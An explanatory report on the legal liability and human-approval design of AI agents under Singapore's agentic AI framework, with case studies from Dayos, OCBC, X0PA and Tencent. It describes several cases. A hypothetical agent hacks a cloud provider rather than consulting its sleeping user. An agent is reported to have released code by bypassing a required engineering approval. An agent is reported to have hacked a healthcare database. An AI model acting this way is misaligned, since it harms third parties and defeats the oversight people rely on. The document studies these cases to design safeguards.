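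The working group also considered rules that would not require a claimant to prove fault, but none fits easily. Singapore's product liability rules cover matters such as consumer goods that fail safety standards, but not losses caused by AI. The European Union has expanded its rules to cover defective AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Some members saw a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from that case, a landowner can be liable for the escape of something dangerous without having been negligent. Other members were wary of calling agents dangerous. The group also looked briefly at the law of agency, under which one person can authorise another to act for them, but decided to concentrate on contract and negligence.

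### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

In one Singapore case, software made contracts while no person was watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside market prices. As a result, the trading algorithm of another company, B2C2, sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades without B2C2's agreement, and B2C2 sued.

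In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether those trades were binding. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing them. Quoine had relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can release a party from a contract if it made a mistake and the other side knew. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

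The majority examined what the programmer of B2C2's software knew. The software was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same result, and the programmer had effectively decided in advance how it would trade. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that mistake. He did not have the necessary knowledge, so the trades stood.

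The minority preferred to ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Such a trader would have seen that a price 250 times the market rate could only have come from a serious error.

The majority's approach is harder to apply to an AI agent. Suppose the importer's purchasing agent finds oak on sale for $12 a cubic metre, because the seller left two zeros off the price, and buys all of it. The model developer knows nothing about the sale. The system provider wrote general instructions to look for good prices, and the employee who started the task asked only for oak. Since none of them specified this purchase, a court would struggle to find anyone whose knowledge it could treat as the importer's. The importer might then keep the oak because nobody there was paying attention. IMDA raises the related concern that companies could escape responsibility by saying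 their agent had behaved unexpectedly.

The minority's test would deal with the oak more sensibly, but it would leave businesses unsure whether an agent's contract was binding until a court had decided what was commercially reasonable. The working group did not choose between the tests, and it considers it an open question whether *Quoine* applies to agents at all. Even if it does, the case is about when a contract binds the parties, not who should compensate a third party whom an agent has harmed.

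There is less of a problem when an agent does what its user asked, because a court can treat the agent's act as carrying out the user's intention. Human approval might also make the majority's test easier to apply. WongPartnership explains that the programmer's knowledge counts from programming until the contract is formed, whereas IMDA mentions only when the program is written. If the importer's manager had to approve the oak purchase, somebody would have seen the price before there was a contract. If the manager realised that the seller had made a mistake and approved the purchase anyway, the importer might lose its bargain. This is an inference from the case, since the court was not considering approvals.

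### Harm that nobody intended

The working group applied negligence law to a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y, which warns in its terms that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for its actions. She tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. Later, she instructs it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her personal details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the cloud company's servers, causing further disruption and exposing other customers' data, which leads to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent considered consulting Alice but concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

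It is hard to say who was negligent. Alice did more than many users would. Expecting her to watch the agent constantly would defeat much of its purpose. The group suggested judging someone like her as a "reasonable non-technical user". Y could have tested how reliably its agent followed instructions, and the model developer could have better trained the model to refuse illegal acts. The maker of the browser tool is harder to blame, because the tool carried out the agent's clicks correctly. Y may not even owe the cloud company a duty of care, since a duty to everyone its agent might affect would have almost no limit.

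Foreseeability is another problem, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Courts generally limit compensation to the types of harm a defendant could have foreseen, but the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. For example, a company might not expect its trading agent to steal from other people's accounts, but it would expect that a trading agent could lose people money. Some members of the group went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so those who build and use them have accepted the risk. Josephine Teo's remark in July that agents' errors are "honestly not completely well understood", quoted in The Business Times' *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*, could support that argument.

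If knowing that agents are unpredictable made every result foreseeable, the foreseeability test would no longer exclude anything. The argument is more convincing when limited to harms that follow from the powers somebody gave the agent. The importer could foresee that an agent able to edit bank details and send money might pay the wrong person, but Alice could hardly foresee that an agent she used to book classes would attack a data centre.

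A good claim may still fail for lack of proof. Several companies shaped the agent's behaviour, and a claimant may be unable to obtain their code or training data. The agent's own explanation is not a reliable substitute, because the reasoning a model gives may not reflect how it reached a decision. Some members of the group thought courts could handle these difficulties as they do in other technical disputes. Others thought the difficulties were much worse than usual because the companies hold so much of the information.

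Strict liability would avoid much of this. The group discussed letting a victim claim from any of several companies, or making one company pay first and recover a share from the others. The second arrangement resembles the framework's approach to accountability, where the deployer is accountable to outsiders and pursues its suppliers afterwards. Opponents feared open-ended claims and argued that strict liability would treat careful companies no better than careless ones. The second objection is weaker if each company's final share depends on how careful it was. Some members proposed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer services, or capping the amount. The group did not recommend a particular scheme, and for now a victim in the cloud company's position may have to bear the loss.

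### Whether following the framework counts as reasonable care

SingaporeLegalAdvice argues that courts and regulators may consider whether a deployer followed the framework when deciding whether it acted reasonably. It gives the example of an automated investment service whose agent misunderstands an instruction and sells the wrong holdings. A court could ask whether the service had limited the size of trades, tested the agent and let customers confirm or override its actions. The website cites no decided case, so this is opinion, but it is plausible. A court has to compare the deployer with a reasonable organisation in its position, and government guidance is some evidence of what such an organisation would know.

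Following the framework would not be a complete defence. Much of it asks organisations to consider measures and adapt them to their circumstances, so two deployers could both claim to follow it while taking very different amounts of care. A deployer could also comply on paper by appointing an approver who does not understand the payments. The working group generally agreed that someone who puts too few safeguards on the part of the system they control falls below the standard of care, but it could not say how many would be enough. It also recognised that people cannot review every step a fast-moving agent takes, and suggested requiring their authorisation only for the more significant decisions.

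A claimant could also use the guidance against a deployer. An importer that let its agent make large payments unsupervised would have to explain why it ignored the advice on human review that MDDI gave Parliament in May. The importer could reply that the guidance is voluntary, but a claimant in negligence needs to show only that the importer failed to take reasonable care, not that it broke a rule.

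Records of approvals could help either side. IMDA reports suggestions to require record-keeping, or to adopt presumptions that would make it easier for claimants to prove their case. For the importer, the most useful record would show that the finance manager saw both the old and new bank details and telephoned the merchant before approving the payment. A log that contains only the word "approved" doesn't show that anyone checked the details. If it also shows that the same person approved 200 payments in ten minutes, it may help the merchant more than the importer. Deployers should still keep detailed records, because without them they may be unable to show that anyone checked.

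### Whether an approver could be blamed

An approver who skips a required check could be at fault. In its working notes, the group lists errors an end user might make, including failing to review an agent's work at a designated point and accepting its output without a required verification. The notes mention negligence and contract as possible grounds for liability, and an employer's own policies as a separate matter. They do not discuss an approver who made the required check but had no way of detecting the error.

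Under ordinary negligence principles, that approver should have a good defence, because the law requires only reasonable care. Suppose the accounts clerk at the furniture importer receives a request to pay $18,000 to the timber merchant. The request shows the right name and a matching order, but not that the agent changed the bank details two minutes earlier. If the clerk has no other way to see the change, approving the payment is not careless. If the request displays the new account number in red and she ignores it, her defence is much weaker. The standard could also be higher for someone with more expertise, so a finance director might have to notice signs of invoice fraud that a new clerk would miss.

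The importer might still be liable even if the clerk is not, because whoever designed the request left out the one fact she needed. The group's notes also list inadequate oversight, missing approval thresholds and poor training of supervisors as errors by those who operate an agent. SingaporeLegalAdvice warns that an organisation may be liable for how its systems operate even when no employee was at fault. The clerk could still be treated unfairly at work, since an employer may discipline someone whom no court would hold liable.

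Sometimes an agent bypasses the approver. One member of the working group described an agent that had fixed a software bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the change. He was off work in a different time zone, so the agent found a way to release the change without him. It would be hard to blame him for an approval he never gave. A claimant would have more reason to ask who built a checkpoint that the agent could avoid, and why nobody else was available to respond to the request.

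### What ministers said in October and November

The journalist Elysia Tan reported that Members of Parliament raised the risks of agents again in October, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. A few days earlier, Josephine Teo had written that an agent can cause harm without evading its controls, for example when somebody has given it too much authority. She wanted human oversight to increase with the potential impact of an action, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*.

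In her written reply on 6 October, Teo said the government was studying whether essential services and other high-risk uses need new safeguards. According to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, organisations might have to test their systems more thoroughly, produce evidence of their precautions that outsiders can check, and accept tighter limits on deployment and closer supervision by regulators. Such evidence could be particularly useful in a liability dispute, because a court would not have to rely only on the deployer's own account. Teo also said that limits on AI should reflect how sensitive the data and systems are, how much autonomy the AI has, how severe the harm could be, and how far it could be repaired.

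The next day, Tan Kiat How discussed the government's review of its frameworks and added that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents. Sector regulators work with critical infrastructure operators on safeguards, some of them mandatory. He also pointed out that employees may start using AI tools on their own, which makes it harder for a company to show that it had control of its agents. Neither minister announced a new rule on liability.

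On 4 November, Jasmin Lau told Parliament that confidence in agents depends on knowing which agent is acting, what authority it has, and who must answer for the result. She said this matters more as agents begin to handle financial transactions and sensitive information, AsiaOne reported. In the importer's case, it would mean knowing which agent paid the fraudster, whether it had permission to change the bank details, and which manager should deal with the merchant. GovTech's planned registry is meant to record some of this for public agencies. A victim with this information would know whom to approach, but would still need a legal claim to recover money from a company that refused to pay.

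## Which actions need a person's approval

Once a deployer has settled who is responsible for an agent, it has to decide when the agent must stop and ask one of those people. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, which set how much an agent may do alone, and four kinds of checkpoint, which identify actions that should wait for a person. The deployer has to set the exact limits for both, so two careful companies could choose different ones for the same agent.

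### The four levels of human involvement

The furniture importer's bill-paying agent could work at any of IMDA's four levels:

| Level | When the agent needs approval | How the importer's agent might work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | A clerk approves each step: opening the invoice, matching it with an order, paying it |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps | The agent reads and matches invoices alone, but asks before it changes the accounts or pays |
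| Agent operates, human approves | At critical steps or failures | The agent pays bills of up to $2,000 alone, and asks about larger ones or when it cannot find an order |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never | The agent pays every bill, and the finance manager reads the log on Friday |

At the first three levels, someone could have stopped the fraudulent $18,000 payment, but at the fourth, the finance manager would have found it after the money had gone. Choosing between the two middle levels is harder because IMDA defines "significant" and "critical" steps only by example. An agent that asks only at critical steps might have changed the timber merchant's bank details without approval, and it would have paid a smaller fraudulent request, such as one for $1,800.

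Scales like this are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. IMDA adapted its version from a more recent scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

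IMDA's levels don't include the consultant role, in which the user gives the agent preferences and direction while the agent plans and does the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates how this differs from the approver role with an agent that writes a research report. The agent may ask a consultant what the report should achieve, whereas it picks a format and asks an approver to confirm it. An approver therefore sees a choice the agent has already made, and may approve every step of a plan that nobody wanted. The importer's finance manager could correctly approve twenty payments without anyone asking her whether the firm wanted to pay its suppliers that early. IMDA partly makes up for this by suggesting, in its advice on technical controls, that the agent summarise its understanding of the task and ask for clarification before it starts.

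The same paper treats autonomy as something developers choose, separately from how capable the agent is. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before each action, and can safely let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. If a supplier announces a better model, the deployer may have a reason to reconsider the checkpoints but does not have to remove any of them.

### The four kinds of checkpoint

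The levels describe an agent's general freedom, but a deployer also needs to tell the software which actions must wait for a person's approval. IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint, and each requires the deployer to know something in advance.

**High-stakes actions.** IMDA's examples are editing sensitive data, making a final decision in a high-risk field such as healthcare or law, and doing anything that may trigger liability. The deployer needs to know which of its records are sensitive and which decisions are final, which it can learn by labelling its data and mapping its procedures. Liability is harder to identify because it can depend on the wording of a message. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which IMDA cites for further examples of where to involve people, counts an agent as high-stakes if its communications can create legal liability.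 Software can detect that an agent is about to send an email much more easily than it can detect that the email misstates a discount, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

A deployer could instead let the agent decide which of its actions need approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this as an unsolved problem, since an agent may not reliably recognise a consequential action. It is safer to attach the checkpoint to something the software can identify, such as a particular tool, database or amount, even if a person then has to review some harmless actions.

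**Irreversible actions.** IMDA's examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The deployer needs a list of the agent's tools that records whether the company can undo what each one does and how long it has to do so. Irreversible actions are the easiest to detect, because the tool usually shows what the agent is about to do. However, the same action may be reversible in one case and not in another. A company can recover a deleted file if it has a backup, and can often cancel an order that has not shipped. IMDA partly acknowledges this in its list of risk factors, which says that a change is harder to reverse once it has led to a contract or sale. The list also gives a narrower example of irreversible communication, an email to someone outside the organisation. An email telling a colleague the wrong time for a meeting cannot be unsent either, but a second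 email usually fixes the mistake.

**Atypical behaviour.** One of IMDA's examples is an agent that opens a database outside the scope of its work. The deployer only has to define that scope to detect this, and could then block the access instead of asking a person to approve it. The other is an agent that selects a delivery route twice as long as the median distance. Detecting this requires a record of normal routes and a sensible comparison. If the median delivery is 8 kilometres, a person must approve any route of 16 kilometres or more. A company that serves both a city and the surrounding countryside would then need approval for nearly every rural delivery, unless it calculated a separate median for each area.

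A new agent has no such record of its own. The deployer could use the routes its drivers took before, or supervise the agent closely for the first few weeks while collecting data. Either way, someone should check the record before relying on it. If the agent has been choosing bad routes from its first day, the software will treat them as normal.

IMDA suggests letting users add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount, because people who use the same agent may differ in how much risk they accept. The software has to identify which user the agent is acting for, and the user has to know enough about the agent to choose a sensible limit. Someone who has never seen the agent buy anything may require approval only for purchases above $500, and the agent could then make ten purchases of $90 without approval. IMDA describes these limits as going beyond the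 organisation's own, so users should be able to add approval requirements but not remove a checkpoint that the organisation requires.

One action can fall under several of these headings. A large payment to a new supplier is high-stakes, irreversible and perhaps atypical, and it may also exceed the user's limit. The deployer does not need to decide which heading fits best, as long as at least one makes the agent stop. The more serious gap is actions that fit none of the headings, which are easy to miss because nobody has thought of them yet. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that relying on constraints alone assumes you can predict how an agent will fail. Checkpoints on atypical behaviour reduce this problem somewhat, but the deployer still has to guess which behaviour to measure.

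### How three companies decided

*Dayos* sells Hero, a platform that automates work in business software from companies such as Oracle and SAP. It used Hero to build an agent for its own IT requests, which replaced its previous ticketing system within 45 days. The agent reads every request (or "ticket"), judges how urgent and complex it is, and either deals with it or passes it to a person. Before deploying the agent, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

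- **Tier 1, 60% of tickets.** These include password resets, access requests and questions about the status of a request. The agent proposes a solution, and the employee who made the request accepts it or objects until the ticket is closed. No engineer is involved, but a designated reviewer audits a selection biweekly, using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence score.
- **Tier 2, 30% of tickets.** These include changes to the chart of accounts (the list of categories in a company's bookkeeping) and failed connections between systems. The agent examines the logs, looks for the cause and proposes a fix, and a qualified engineer must approve the fix before the agent carries it out.
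- **Tier 3, 10% of tickets.** These include security changes, changes to permissions and the release of new software into live use. People do all of this work. Dayos may let the agent do some of it later, once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved themselves.

Out of 1,000 tickets, engineers would review 300 proposals and handle 100 tickets themselves, while the other 600 would never reach them. Dayos's third question, the most unusual, resembles the 2020 framework's footnote on whether involving a person was feasible. A company could misuse it by deciding that reviewing a dangerous action was impractical and then letting the agent proceed. Dayos does not say how it weighs the three scores, but its third tier shows a better response, which is to keep dangerous work away from the agent altogether. IMDA's four levels do not include that option, though IMDA says elsewhere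 that some tasks are unsuitable for agents.

Some actions in the first tier can do lasting damage, although Dayos says that all of them are reversible. Dayos is probably right about most status questions. But if the agent gives someone access to a confidential folder, withdrawing the access later does not make the person forget what they read. A password reset can be just as serious if the request came from an impostor, who would have no reason to object to the result. It is also unclear how Dayos distinguishes an "access request", which the agent may handle alone, from a "permission modification", which it may not touch. The agent sorts the incoming tickets itself, so a sorting mistake could keep a ticket from reaching the engineers. The audits might reveal such mistakes, but only afterwards and only in the tickets that the reviewer selects.

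OCBC, a Singapore bank, takes a more cautious approach at its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore. AI agents there help staff write "Source of Wealth" memos, which set out where a client's money came from so that the bank can avoid handling the proceeds of crime. The agents read documents such as tax submissions, company reports and dividend statements, then draft the memo according to the bank's guidelines and benchmarks. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. The agents cannot decide whether to accept a client or offer credit.

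People review the work at critical points, including after the agents have assessed the income and financial documents. Designated reviewers then validate and approve the result. The earlier review is valuable because a wrong figure can be hard to notice in a finished memo. Suppose an agent reads a dividend of $400,000 over five years as $400,000 a year. The dividends would then appear to account for the client's $2 million, and a reviewer who saw only the draft would have little reason to question it. A reviewer who compared the extracted figure with the dividend statement could catch the mistake before the drafting agent used it.

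Such a review still depends on the documents the agents were given and on what the agents extracted from them. If an agent overlooks a loan, the reviewer may not realise it is missing. OCBC does not say how often reviewers return to the original documents. Checking every figure against them would use up much of the time the agents save, but the bank could require it for the few figures that account for most of the client's wealth.

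*X0PA*, which sells recruitment software, uses agents to score and rank candidates, but recruiters and hiring managers decide on the shortlist and the final selection. They see the scores and the reasons for each ranking, and can override the agents' recommendations. The company also trains them on the mistakes its agents are likely to make. An agent may misread an unconventional career, or give a less certain assessment of somebody with little recorded history. An interviewing agent may miss details of communication style or expertise in a particular field.

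This is better than general advice to be careful, because recruiters know which candidates deserve a second look, but they still have to find them. If 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 that the agent ranks highest, the agent has in effect rejected the other 280, even though a person approved the shortlist. A good engineer who spent six years caring for a parent might be ranked 140th. The recruiter would also need to read some of the lower-ranked applications, particularly those where the agent reported low confidence. X0PA also uses recruiters' feedback to refine the system, which may improve it but could teach it a recruiter's prejudices if nobody checks the feedback.

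All three cases are the companies' own accounts, which IMDA collects by inviting organisations to submit examples of responsible deployment. Dayos reports that it saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. None of the three reports how many of the agents' proposals reviewers rejected or how many errors the reviewers missed. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* encourages businesses to benchmark their practices against IMDA's cases. One of the law firm's lawyers contributed to the update. The benchmarking is useful for seeing where a company might put a checkpoint, but the cases don't show how well the checkpoint would work.

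### A retailer with 1,000 actions a day

The three companies had to leave some actions unreviewed or do without some of the agent's help. An invented example shows how large that trade-off can be. An online retailer uses an agent to answer customers' complaints. On an average day, the agent looks up 700 orders and customer records, sends 200 emails and pays 100 refunds, of which 80 are for $100 or less. An employee takes two minutes to review each approval request.

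IMDA lists both communications and payments as irreversible, so a literal reading of its advice would require a person to approve every email and refund. The retailer could choose a looser rule and require approval only for refunds above $100.

| Action | Number per day | Approvals under the literal reading | Approvals for large refunds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Emails | 200 | 200 | 0 |
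| Small refunds | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Large refunds | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **300** | **20** |
| **Time needed** | | **10 hours** | **40 minutes** |

Ten hours is more than one employee's working day. The agent might still save some work if staff would otherwise spend five minutes on each email or refund. But the retailer would have to employ people who did almost nothing except approve requests, and they would probably stop reading the requests carefully.

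IMDA does not require approval for every irreversible action. It says that checkpoints "can include" such actions, and its third level allows an agent to make small payments without asking. MDDI's advice in May that irreversible actions need human review is harder to reconcile with allowing those payments. "Review" could include a later audit, but an audit would not reverse a payment.

Under the looser rule, 280 irreversible actions a day go ahead without a person's approval. Suppose the 80 small refunds average $30 each and the agent wrongly pays 2% of them. Those one or two mistakes a day would cost the retailer about $48. Reviewing all 80 refunds would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, which at $30 an hour would cost $80, and the reviewer would still miss some mistakes, so the retailer would lose money by checking. If the agent were wrong 10% of the time, the mistakes would cost $240 a day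 and the balance would change. The retailer therefore needs to measure the error rate before it relaxes the rule, perhaps by reviewing every refund for the first two weeks.

The emails are riskier, and a dollar limit does not control that risk. An email might disclose one customer's address to another, or promise a replacement that the retailer does not have. One serious disclosure of personal data could cost more than a year of mistaken small refunds. But most of the 200 emails probably tell customers that a parcel is on its way.

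A compromise would be to separate the emails by what they can contain. Suppose 150 of them use fixed templates that the agent can only fill in with details of the customer's own order. The agent could send these without approval. Software could check the other 50 and send any that include an attachment or mention compensation to a person. If there were 10 of these a day, the retailer would have 30 approvals in total, which would take an hour. The additional 20 minutes would be spent on the emails where a mistake could do the most damage. The retailer would still accept some risk from the 40 non-template emails sent without approval, and the software might miss a promise in unusual wording.

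The lookups don't need approval under either rule, but they carry some risk because they give the agent access to customers' personal information. If the agent began opening the records of people who had not complained, that would be atypical behaviour, and the retailer would want the agent to stop.

### Harm that builds up in small steps

Each of the retailer's rules applies to one action at a time, so a customer owed $600 for six chairs could receive six refunds of $100 without a person approving any of them. The agent might split the refund just because it processes each chair separately, not to avoid the checkpoint. A dishonest customer who noticed the pattern could exploit it until someone added up the refunds.

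Errors can also spread from one step to the next. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. The orders may all be of a normal size, so a checkpoint for unusually large orders would not stop them. The risk grows with the length of the task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Real agents may notice and correct some of their errors, but they may also repeat them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that simple errors can compound in fully autonomous agents when no user intervenes. The same can happen between two checkpoints that are far enough apart.

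In other cases, ordinary actions become harmful in combination. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reported that Meta's Muse agent shared the home address of a seller in Canada and arranged for a buyer to go there without the seller's knowledge. Sending a message and arranging a collection are both normal parts of selling online. A person would have seen the problem only by looking at both actions together and knowing that the seller had not agreed.

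Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, argues that the real danger from agents is mistakes that happen quietly, quickly and at scale, and that an organisation may need hours or days to notice them. Adding more checkpoints would not help much, since each small action would still look reasonable to the person approving it. IMDA's answers to this problem are mostly in its advice on technical controls and monitoring:

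- **Rate limits** restrict how often an agent can use a tool. The retailer could stop the agent after 150 refunds in a day.
- **Alert thresholds** warn a person about a pattern, such as too many repeated uses of a tool within a certain time. IMDA suggests that a minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a more serious one might pause the agent until somebody has looked at it.
- **Anomaly detection** uses statistics or machine learning to find unusual sequences of actions, and might notice six refunds to one customer in a minute.
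- **Agents that monitor other agents** can flag inconsistencies in real time, although two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.
- **Denial by default** blocks an action when the agent tries something new for which the deployer has no approval policy. This closes gaps in the list of checkpoints, but does nothing about small actions that the deployer has already allowed.

Some of these controls create a checkpoint by making the agent stop when its actions add up to something unusual. They complement limits on single actions. Partnership on AI similarly recommends layers of controls that operate before an action, during it and across several steps, since no single control catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost as much as deploying the agents, and that badly adjusted alerts may overwhelm the people who receive them.

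Ant International also builds checks into the agents its employees design, to prevent cascading errors. For example, the software may try to reconstruct the original task from the agent's output, or compare the answer with those of other models. If a check fails, the agent tries again and the user is told. After a set number of failures, the task ends. Such checks could catch an invented stock figure before the agent orders anything. They would be less useful for the six refunds, because each refund correctly carries out its own small task.

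A limit on the total value of an agent's actions would be simpler. IMDA does not recommend one in its general advice, but Terminal 3's payroll credential contains one, set at base salaries plus a margin. The retailer's small refunds normally total $2,400 a day, so it could require the agent to stop and ask once the day's total reached $3,000. If the agent misread a new returns policy and paid 110 small refunds a day instead of 80, the $3,300 total would exceed that ceiling on the first day, while a limit of 150 refunds would not be reached. A separate ceiling for each customer would deal with the case of the six chairs.

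Testing before launch can also find some of these problems. The Straits Times reported that the starter kit IMDA released in October helps organisations check the decisions an agent makes along the way as well as the result. A tester could ask the retailer's agent to refund six chairs and see whether it asks for approval, but only if the tester thinks of that case.

A slower error could stay below every limit. If the misreading led to only 10 wrong refunds a day, total refunds would be $2,700 a day, which is within the ceiling, but the retailer would lose nearly $110,000 over a year. A regular audit, the least technical remedy, may be the best one. Dayos uses one for its lowest-risk tickets. One in nine of the small refunds would be wrong, so an employee who read a random 20 of them each week would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. This assumes that the employee knows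 the returns policy and recognises the mistake. The audit would take 40 minutes a week, and if the first one caught the error, the retailer would have lost about $2,100.

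## How approval is requested and enforced

An approval depends on several pieces of software as well as a person, and any of them can fail. Suppose the furniture importer lets its agent pay small bills alone but requires approval for anything above $2,000. The fraudulent $18,000 invoice arrives in the timber merchant's name, and the agent prepares to pay it. A sound approval step would then work like this:

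1. The agent fills in a request to the payment tool, giving the payee, account number and amount.
2. Software outside the model compares the request with the importer's rules and holds it, because the amount is above the limit.
3. The software sends the finance manager a summary of the payment.
4. She approves, rejects or changes it.
5. If she approves, the software sends exactly the payment she saw. If she rejects it, the software cancels the request and informs the agent. It logs her decision either way.

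If the agent can still change the account number after the finance manager approves a payment, the bank may send the money to an account she never approved. The software should tie her approval to the details she saw on her screen and ask her again if any of them change.

### What the approver sees and how they reply

IMDA recommends that requests be short and clear, without long logs or raw data that an approver would struggle to interpret. It gave the same advice in January, but Version 1.5 goes further on several points:

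| Subject | Advice in January | Added in Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the request | A short, clear request with context | The risk of the action, and useful data such as a confidence score |
| Form of reply | Approve or reject a simple action; edit a complex plan | A written justification for high-risk actions |
| No approver available | None | Refuse the action by default |
| The agent's reasoning | Train approvers to notice inconsistent reasoning | A warning that written reasoning may not explain what the agent did |

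The addition about risk matters because a clear request can still omit the key fact, such as the timber merchant's changed bank details. A good request would show that the details have changed, that the new ones came only from the invoice, and that the importer may be unable to recover the money.

If the agent writes the whole summary, it may leave out the changed account because it treated the change as routine. Ordinary software can copy the account number and the time of the last change from the importer's records, so the agent only needs to supply its explanation. The request can also link to the invoice so the approver can check it.

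The best way for an approver to reply depends on the action. IMDA suggests a simple choice between approving and rejecting when an agent wants to open a database. For a more complex request, such as a plan with many steps, letting the approver edit the plan may be more productive. If the importer's agent proposes to pay 20 suppliers on Monday, the finance manager may want to delay three of the payments until Friday. The manager can specify that change by editing the plan, whereas the agent would have to guess it if the plan were simply rejected.

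An agent might not follow an approved plan, however. IMDA lists drifting from an earlier plan among the ways agents go wrong. To enforce the finance manager's changes, the software would have to compare each payment with the edited plan.

For high-risk actions, the deployer can require a written justification for both approvals and rejections. This is sensible because requiring reasons only for rejections would make approval the easier choice. But an approver in a hurry can simply write "looks fine", so a specific question would be more useful, such as "How did you confirm the new account number?" The finance manager could not answer truthfully without checking the number, and her answer would also give the importer a better record if the merchant later complained.

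### How much one approval covers

An approver can authorise a single action, a group of similar actions, or everything within limits fixed beforehand. This choice greatly affects how much time approval takes. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while model usage charges made up 20% to 25%. The figures are second-hand and cover one kind of agent, but they show why a business would want each approval to cover more actions.

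Suppose the importer pays 120 bills a month over 20 working days:

| Scope of approval | How it might work | Approvals a month | What nobody reviews beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The finance manager approves every payment | 120 | Anything the request leaves out |
| A session | She approves the first payment each day, and the agent makes similar ones until evening | 20 | The other 100 payments |
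| A mandate | She fixes the suppliers, their bank accounts and a total for the month | 1 | All 120 individual payments |

A mandate can still protect better than a session approval. If the finance manager has fixed the timber merchant's old account number in the mandate, the software will block the $18,000 payment to the fraudster, whereas a session approval for "supplier payments" could let it through. The mandate is safer here because its limits are exact and she set them before anyone sent her a convincing invoice.

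#### CodeBuddy: one action, a session or a command

CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, uses different scopes for different tools. By default, it may read files and list the contents of folders without asking. IMDA describes the other defaults as follows:

- **Editing files** needs approval, which lasts for that session. The developer has to approve edits again in the next one.
- **Running shell commands**, the typed instructions that control a computer, needs approval. This approval is permanent for the project or command.
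- **Fetching material from the web** needs approval.
- **Using outside tools through MCP** depends on rules that allow the use, refuse it or make the agent ask. A newly connected server also has to pass a trust check before its first use.

A rule set to "ask" lets the developer judge a single use of a tool in context. A longer-lasting approval saves time on repetitive work. If CodeBuddy runs the same test command 40 times a day, a developer who approves it once avoids 199 further requests in a five-day week. Oddly, approval for shell commands lasts longer than approval for edits, even though a shell command can also change or delete files. Permanently approving one harmless command is reasonable, but permanently approving all commands in a project would leave the developer very little to review.

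An approved command may not always do the same thing. A command that runs a project's tests runs whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have edited those files since the developer approved the command. The developer would also have to review those edits to know what the command now does.

Tencent also tries to make individual requests easier to understand by having CodeBuddy explain complicated commands and any side effects in plain language. In the case study's example, a line of code copies a database, compresses the copy and saves it in a backup folder. CodeBuddy explains these steps, warns that the developer will have to enter a password, and adds that the original database will not change. A developer who could not read the code would know roughly what they were approving. They might still overlook a privacy problem, because the command creates a second copy of every customer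 record and the explanation leaves out who can open the backup folder.

CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval if a familiar command becomes suspicious. For example, a developer may have permanently allowed a command that fetches documentation from a website. If the agent later adds a second instruction that writes an unexpected file to the computer, CodeBuddy can require a person to approve the command despite the earlier permission. This reduces the risk of permanent approvals only if the monitoring recognises the change, and the case study does not report how often it does.

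Users and organisations can also set default permissions for each project. Tencent suggests that a prototype with no access to live systems may justify looser rules for routine edits, while a project with passwords or customer data needs stricter ones. If a prototype turns into a real product, somebody has to remember to tighten the settings.

#### Terminal 3: a mandate for each pay run

Terminal 3's payroll credential is a mandate in which the human resources director sets the agent's records, rates, expense rules (including eligible categories and daily allowances) and maximum payment before each pay run. Hardware enforces these terms by checking every action in a secure area separate from the agent.

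If the company had 200 employees, the director could make one careful decision each month instead of approving 200 payments. Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, recommended hard limits of this kind at a conference in Singapore. He compared them to blocking credit card transactions above a certain value or volume, according to Computer Weekly's *Building security and trust in AI agents* (2025).

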